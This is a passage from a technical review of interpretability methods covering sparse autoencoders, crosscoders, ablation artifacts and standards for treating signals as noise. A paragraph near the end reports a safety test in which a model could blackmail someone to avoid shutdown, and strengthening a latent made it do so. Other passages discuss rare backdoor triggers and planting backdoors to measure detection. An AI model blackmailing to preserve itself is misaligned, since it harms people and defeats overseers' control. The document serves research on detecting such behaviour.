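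Minder and colleagues also checked the result against the models' behavior. They added the chat version of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far its predictions still were from those of the normal chat model. They focused on the start of the answer, where the base and chat models differ most. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most exclusive closed 50% of this gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the latents that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest. But when the researchers ranked that crosscoder's latents by the new test instead of by direction length, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The original crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models, but direction length did not identify the latents responsible for it.

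The exclusive latents that remain after this filtering are relevant to safety. They include several for different reasons to refuse, one for false statements by the user, and one for questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% fired mainly on chat template tokens, which many other studies leave out. Strengthening a latent for harmful requests while the model read a question about making cheese caused the model to begin its answer by saying that it could not provide instructions.

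The new training is also biased, because it selects latents by their total benefit to both models. It favors a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 for each model (1.2 in total) over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1 for the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model, which produced more latents that looked exclusive but no more that passed the test. Even a latent that passes may not represent a new concept, because a crosscoder can't show whether chat training created the concept or only changed when the model uses it.

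### Latents that change with the random seed

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If SAEs recovered a fixed set of features, the seed should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize average similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

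By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, while two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with more latents overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Many of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. On average, latents that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions, but keeping only recurring latents would discard some interpretable ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

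Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, that researchers should routinely measure and improve consistency. Without it, nobody can replicate a finding about a latent that exists in only one dictionary, and researchers have to label every new dictionary from scratch. Anyone who removes a latent to change a model's behavior also assumes that the latent is well defined. They say useful latents may be good enough for exploration but are not good enough for claims about causes or safety.

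Their measure is the average similarity of paired decoder directions:

(1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are a pair from the two dictionaries, and n is the number of pairs. A TopK SAE for Pythia 160M reached 0.80. This isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because Song and colleagues used a dictionary half as large, trained it on a different part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent result. An average can also be high when many latents are unmatched. If 70% of the pairs have a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average is 0.80.

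The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction came close to that of the 500-million-token SAE with much less data, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that the latents would stay the same with more training.

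### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

A latent can change from run to run even when the signal behind it doesn't. Suppose the activations vary within a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with two perpendicular directions, and another with the same directions rotated by 45 degrees. No latent in one would have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a latent in the other, even though both SAEs describe the same plane.

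Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which were confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was similar between runs. The subspace that dense latents span in language models is also similar between runs. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in language models carry little information on average for reconstruction or prediction. Discarding them is therefore less of a loss, though there may be exceptions.

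Extra latents can also make correct latents unstable from one training run to the next. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features. The dictionaries matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to each other was only 0.77. An SAE with extra latents can represent one feature in several equally good ways, so the result varies between runs.

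Instability is therefore a good reason to distrust a latent's label, but not to discard the signal. A researcher who suspects that a subspace is stable can compare the subspaces between runs, or remove the whole subspace from the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

Discarding unstable latents would also remove rare concepts more often than common ones. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the group that fired most often. Song and colleagues point out that rare features may be critical.

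Stability across training runs does not prove that a latent is real. A penalty that distorts the dictionary does so in every run, so its artifacts can recur as reliably as real features. Minder and colleagues tested a crosscoder that another group had trained with the original penalty, and many of its supposedly exclusive latents showed the same problems. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a similar penalty on the latents' values were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs.

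### A latent that seemed to be about making bombs

Researchers usually judge a latent by a display of the texts on which it fires most strongly. The display depends on which texts they search, and Chen and Lindsey found that this had made some of their own published displays misleading. They had argued that the attribution graph for a refused request about bombs contained no latents specific to making bombs, but readers who opened the displays could find latents that seemed to be about making bombs specifically.

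Chen and Lindsey labeled the latents with an internal dataset but made the public displays from an open-source one. To show that the open-source dataset was too narrow, they wrote more varied prompts and measured each latent's activation as a percentage of the highest value in its display.

| Prompt, for the latent labeled "bomb" | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| A username containing "bombay" | 115% |
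| A question about "bomb" as slang | 114% |
| A request for a meme about a bomb emoji | 112% |
| The start of a Python class named "Bomb" | 90% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89% |

The latent responds to the word in almost any setting. A second latent represents harmful requests more generally. It reached 68% on both the prompt about making a bomb and one about making a chemical weapon.

Automated scoring might not have caught the mistake. If nearly every text with "bomb" in the dataset is about building one, the description "making bombs" correctly predicts where the latent fires and scores well on new texts from the same dataset. A monitor that relied on this description would raise an alarm over a username. Chen and Lindsey recommend asking which kinds of text a dataset lacks and trying new prompts, by hand or with methods that search for text that strongly activates a latent.

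### Controls and appearances

None of these artifacts could be recognized by appearance alone. The latents from random networks had accurate descriptions, and the original crosscoder sorted its latents into three clearly separate groups, for the base model, the chat model and both. The falsely exclusive latents tended to have worse descriptions, but so do many dense latents that track something real. Detecting each artifact required a control: an untrained network, a search for the latent in the other model, or prompts from outside the dataset.

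Each control tests only one claim. A latent that passes the crosscoder test is missing from the base model, but its label may still be wrong, and a correctly labeled latent may still describe something that an untrained network would also show. Researchers therefore need a combination of controls that fits the claim before they dismiss a signal as noise.

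## Tests for calling a signal noise

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a signal is noise. They mostly check whether removing the signal changes the network's behavior, whether including it makes the activations shorter to describe, whether some task goes better without it, and whether anyone can say what it means. The same signal can pass one of these tests and fail another. Each result also depends on the data, so a test that finds nothing is good evidence that the signal is noise only if the test would have found something had the signal mattered.

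### Artifacts are relative to a claim

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in laboratory experiments. In "Experimental Artefacts" (2021), the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen define an artifact as a systematic deviation in the data that is caused by something other than the target of the study and makes the data a worse guide to that target. An article from their university, WashU, titled *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, describes one of their examples. Kidney stones produce sparkles in an ultrasound image. For an anatomist the sparkles are artifacts, since nothing in the kidney sparkles, but for a doctor they indicate a stone.

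*Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter* (Feest, 2022) defines an artifact as a conclusion that researchers wrongly draw because they are mistaken about how their data came about. For example, biochemists thought for some years that they had discovered a new organelle in bacteria, the mesosome. The structure was really in their samples, but they had produced it themselves when preparing the samples for the electron microscope, so they were wrong to conclude that living bacteria have it.

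On both accounts, researchers must state a claim before they can say whether a signal is an artifact. If a head gives 98% of its attention to the first token, this is good evidence that the head is inactive but misleading evidence that the first word matters to the sentence. Similarly, an opposite pair of dense latents is an artifact if someone concludes that the network has two separate features, but a result if they conclude that the activations vary along a line.

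*When remediating one artifact results in another* (Colaço, 2024) adds that artifacts are stable, so collecting more data in the same way does not remove them. The random variation described in the first section is therefore not an artifact in this sense. Colaço also warns that removing one artifact can create another. Brain-imaging researchers had reported that as children age, their short-range brain connections weaken and their long-range ones strengthen. Head movement turned out to produce similar patterns, and the reported effect usually disappeared after researchers corrected for movement. But the corrected data contained a new artifact from breathing. A penalty that removes dense latents could likewise create a new artifact if it leaves behind fragments that look like separate concepts.

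### Whether removal changes behavior

By the causal standard, a signal is noise if the network behaves the same without it. Unlike correlations, this test can show what the network does with a signal. For example, ablating the dense entropy direction in Gemma 2 2B showed that it affects the model's confidence, and repeating the ablation with normalization frozen showed how.

To remove a component, a researcher has to replace its output with another value, which can itself disrupt the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of the information the component carried about the input, from "spoofing", in which the new value gives later layers false or contradictory information.

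Suppose a component has the value 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the loss is the squared difference from the true value. Replacing the component with zero gives an average loss of (81 + 121)/2 = 101. Replacing it with the mean, 10, gives 1, and replacing it with its value on a random other input gives 2. All three remove the component's information about the current input, so nearly all of the 101 comes from removing a constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends the mean or a resampled value because both keep the information that is constant across the dataset and delete what varies.

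Li and Janson go further and search for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The method was tested on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the loss with the best constant was 11% of the loss with zeros, 18% of that with resampled values and 33% of that with the mean. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the loss from the usual replacements.

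Replacing a signal with a constant, even the best one, can't show whether the network needs that constant. It would make the activation spikes in Llama 2 look unimportant, since the model works normally when their averages replace them but fails completely when zeros do. Testing for that need means removing the constant too, and the result then mixes the loss of the constant with the effect of a value that later layers have never received.

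### Activations the network would never produce

Changing part of an activation can create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a geometric argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a disk of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and lies outside the disk. They also found that three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, produce activations that depart from the natural distribution.

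A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave dormant. Such a pathway may produce the behavior the researcher predicted, which would seem to confirm a mechanism the network doesn't use. It may also change behavior that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim, which fits the philosophical accounts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such cases are hard to detect because nobody knows which interventions in a real network work for the right reason.

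Ablation can also make a meaningless signal look important. For example, removing the SAE latents that Delisle and Tan studied did harm mostly because other latents no longer canceled out. Craver discusses a similar problem in neuroscience in *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail*. A tool may manipulate exactly the right cells and still produce activity unlike anything in a living brain, so Craver treats precision and physiological relevance as separate virtues.

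### Components that seem to take over

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers remove part of a language model, other parts often compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is imperfect and noisy, but strong enough to hide the loss of a component. A component that matters in the intact model can therefore seem dispensable when researchers ablate it.

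In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this apparent repair was already happening before any neurons were deleted. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They varied these neurons' signal, rather than just deleting the neurons, on a scale called λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true and a false version of the statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version.

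If a neuron is 8 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, the halfway point is 5, and a replacement value v corresponds to

λ = (v − 5)/3

Setting this neuron to zero gives λ = −1.67. That doesn't remove the signal. It pushes it well past "false".

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other neurons contributed to the right answer at each λ, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

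E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the neuron contributes at λ = 0, and γ is its response to the core neurons. The researchers tested 81 neurons and other directions, of which 68 responded reliably. For 52 of these, γ was negative, so they counteract the core neurons' signal even in the intact model. In Gemma 2 9B, one of them lowered the preference for the right answer by 2.1 in normal operation and raised it by 3.9 after the researchers reversed the core signal strongly enough.

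Ablating one component at a time can mislead researchers who are looking for noise. Suppose a core neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer and causes a counterweight to subtract 4. Deleting the core neuron lowers the score by only 6, because the counterweight no longer subtracts 4. If only the counterweight is deleted, it might look useless or harmful. Ahmad and colleagues studied one simple task and picked directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. It would still be sensible to test a signal at several strengths, and together with other components, before discarding it.

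### Behavior missing from the test data

An ablation shows effects only on the inputs tested. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could get every training example right either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they were properly nested. The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, where the two rules give different answers.

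Some one-layer models followed neither rule and judged these unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit left over from early training had no detectable effect on familiar data but determined the output on the new strings. If so, ablating it on familiar data would not have revealed its role. They also found that, across heads, the effect of ablation on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect on unfamiliar ones.

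A larger test set helps only if it contains the right kind of input. The 3/N bound for silent latents also applies to behaviors, but it holds only for situations that the sample represents.

The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on the causal standard alone. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, so the presence of these heads predicted that behavior well. Yet ablation showed that some of the heads worked against the rule. A signal that reliably accompanies a behavior can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't cause the behavior.

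### Training SAEs on their effect on predictions

Some researchers build the causal standard into SAE training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs to keep the model's predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. These SAEs needed significantly fewer active latents per input than ordinary SAEs for the same effect on the model's performance.

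The short extra round of training that McDougall and colleagues gave a few of their SAEs is a cheaper version of this. Its loss is

(S + αβK)/(1 + β)

S is the squared reconstruction error, and K measures how far the model's predictions move. The factor α is S/K, recalculated during training, so β alone sets the balance between the two terms. If S is 4 and K is 0.02, α is 200, and with β at 1 each term contributes 4.

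This should help with weak signals that strongly affect the model's output but that the ordinary sparsity penalty drops. It can't help with a signal whose effects never appear in the training texts. A reconstruction may also produce the right predictions through a pathway the original activation does not use, as Grant and colleagues showed for other interventions.

### Whether the signal shortens the description

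By the compression standard, a signal is noise if including it doesn't make the activations any shorter to describe. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one whose message takes the fewest bits. For each token, the message needs at most about

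L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits for a latent's value and log₂ D is the number needed to specify which of D latents it is. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376. (The comparison flatters the SAE slightly, because it explains only 93% of the variance.)

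The opposite extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active for each text, but specifying it takes about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied by 7 where their formula adds 7. The conclusion holds either way, since both figures are above 1,405.

They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits share. Sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and less sparse ones had latents for small fragments.

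Description length handles some cases better than sparsity does. The number of bits needed to record whether a latent fires is, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is its firing frequency. Suppose "red" and "triangle" each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. Two latents have an L0 of 0.20 and need 0.938 bits. Three latents, for red only, triangle only and red triangle, have a lower L0 of 0.19 but need 0.954 bits. Sparsity favors the combined latent and description length doesn't. (If the two nearly always occur together, the combined latent wins on both counts.)

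Under the same formula, recording whether a dense latent fires takes 1 bit per token if it fires half the time. Recording this for 50 latents that split the signal and each fire on 1% of tokens takes about 4 bits per token. Splitting the dense latent therefore lengthens the description unless it also improves the reconstruction, whereas DeepMind's frequency penalty rewards the split.

However, an average number of bits doesn't measure consequences. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens and saves 1,000 bits each time saves an average of 0.0001 bits per token, even if it detects the trigger of a backdoor. A constant needs no bits per token, but Llama 2 can't work without the constant in its spikes. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for a version that sets the permitted error by its effect on the model's predictions, which would solve the problem with constants but not the one with rare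 latents.

### Whether a task goes better without it

Under the practical standard, researchers may drop a signal if doing so improves results on a task they care about. The clearest success is standardizing outlier dimensions, which brought similarity scores closer to human ratings. The researchers could see this improvement without knowing what the outliers do in the network.

A result on one task may not carry over to another. Peng and colleagues discuss a benchmark of 500 concepts in which four simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at detecting a concept in a text. Prompting and further training also beat SAEs at making a model mention a concept. SAEs do better at finding concepts the researcher can't name beforehand, such as those that predict whether readers will click on a headline. Such a concept might be as familiar as surprise, but a method that needs the concept as an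 input can't find it.

The practical standard is weakest for discovering concepts that nobody thought to include in the benchmark, because a filter can remove them without lowering any score.

### Whether anyone can describe it

Under the interpretability standard, a signal is noise if neither people nor models can say what it represents. A good description is useful because others can test it on new text, as Chen and Lindsey did with the "bomb" latent. But latents from random networks also get accurate descriptions, so an accurate description doesn't prove that a latent is real. A latent that lacks one isn't necessarily noise either, since some dense latents seem to change their meaning from text to text. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

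A description can also fit a latent well and still fail to predict what it does. In the May issue of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report asking a Claude model for the color of grass and finding two latents that both fired on green-related text and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

The latents differed in which later latents they connected to. The one that had no effect on the first prompt connected mostly to latents for the color codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that latent changed the answer to the code for blue. Ablating it on the first prompt alone would have made it look like noise.

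Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, one latent changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
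| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later latents it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions alone, the right latent had an average rank of about 2.8 in a group of five, barely better than the 3 expected from guessing. The full information improved the average to about 2.4, a modest gain in a small, preliminary experiment.

The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Several latents seemed to concern desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation and not just discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. An auditor who had kept one of the others to represent the group would have missed it.

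### Weighing the cost of a mistake

None of these standards gives certainty, so a researcher has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. A simple rule is to keep a signal when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that it matters, L is the loss from missing it if it does, and c is the cost of inspecting it. If p is 0.2%, L is 1,000 and c is 1, the expected loss is 2, so the signal is worth keeping. For a study of grammar, L might be only 10. The expected loss would then be 0.02, and the researcher could reasonably drop the same signal.

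The rule also shows how much weight to give a negative test result. Suppose an ablation would reveal 80% of the signals that matter and never gives a false alarm. If the ablation reveals nothing, p falls from 0.2% to about 0.04% and the expected loss falls to 0.4, so the researcher can drop the signal. If the test data contain so little of the relevant behavior that the ablation would reveal only 30%, p falls only to 0.14% and the expected loss to 1.4, so the signal is still worth keeping.

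In practice p and L are guesses. The rule also assumes that inspection would reveal what the signal does. If inspection would succeed only 40% of the time, inspecting the first signal prevents an expected loss of 0.8, which is too little to justify the effort. Even then, the researcher can easily store the signal and wait for better tools, unless a training penalty has prevented its latent from forming. The rule is most useful for comparing signals when there is time to inspect only a few, because researchers can start with those that have the largest p × L relative to the effort of inspecting them.

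### The eight cases and the four tests

The table shows how far researchers have applied each standard to the signals they discard. "No known test" means there seems to be no published result.

| Signal | Removal changes behavior? | Shortens the description? | Task goes better without it? | Describable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense latents | Yes for the entropy direction, no for some others, most untested | No known test | No known test | Fewer than half in Gemma 2 2B |
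| Dead latents and neurons | Latents: no, on data where they stay silent. Neurons: pruning disabled some backdoors | Observed only on digit images, where descriptions grew longer at about the size at which latents began to die | Pruning and fine-tuning weakened backdoors in image and speech networks | Rarely, for lack of examples |
| Outlier dimensions | Yes in many models, hardly in OPT and Gemma 2, mostly tested with zeros | No known test | Yes for comparing word meanings | Partly, as a push toward common words |
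| Spikes and attention sinks | Yes with zeros, no with averages in Llama 2 | No known test | Mixed: weakening helped in one study, extending helped in another | Yes, mainly as a way to switch heads off |
| High-norm patches | Yes if deleted, hardly if moved to an extra token | No known test | Moving them helps to locate objects in DINOv2 | Partly, as lighting, blur and style |
| Excluded token positions | Yes for the trace of fine-tuning | No known test | Yes for measuring average reconstruction, no for detecting refusal | Yes for fine-tuning subjects and refusal |
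| Reconstruction error | Yes, both the linear and the nonlinear part | No direct test, but part of it is predictable | No, probes for harmful requests got worse | Mostly not |
| Patterns produced by the tool | Latents that falsely seemed exclusive to a chat model explained little of its behavior | Only in toy examples | No direct test | Often yes, which is why they mislead |

The compression column is nearly empty, although the test needs no labels and no changes to the network. Someone could train SAEs with and without a frequency penalty to the same reconstruction error and compare how many bits each needs. The causal column contains less evidence than it appears to, because most of its experiments measured next-token prediction or standard benchmarks. They can't show whether a signal affects deception, refusal or behavior under unusual conditions.

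### What a paper should report about its filters

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that an intervention's outcome depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference data, and that papers often leave these choices implicit. A paper that uses an ablation to justify a filter should state all three.

A paper should also state which claim the filter is meant to protect. Unlike "We removed artifacts," the statement "We removed the first token because its length would dominate the average error" gives readers a reason they can check, and they can see that it doesn't cover a study of fine-tuning.

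A single number is not enough to describe how much a filter removes. Dense latents, for example, are a tiny share of a dictionary but can be a substantial share of the latents active on each token. A paper should therefore report the share of latents or tokens removed, the share of total activity or variance they account for, and the main result with the signal left in. It should also say whether the filter was applied during training, evaluation or display.

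An estimate of what the test could have missed would be most useful of all. To get one, researchers can plant a signal that they know matters, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger, in a copy of the model, then apply the same filter and test without using the trigger. If they plant 20 backdoors and the test reveals 6, it detects about 30% of such signals, and readers can use that figure in the decision rule. The figure would be rough, because planted backdoors may be easier or harder to find than behavior that arises by itself, but it would be far more informative than a statement that ablation had no effect.
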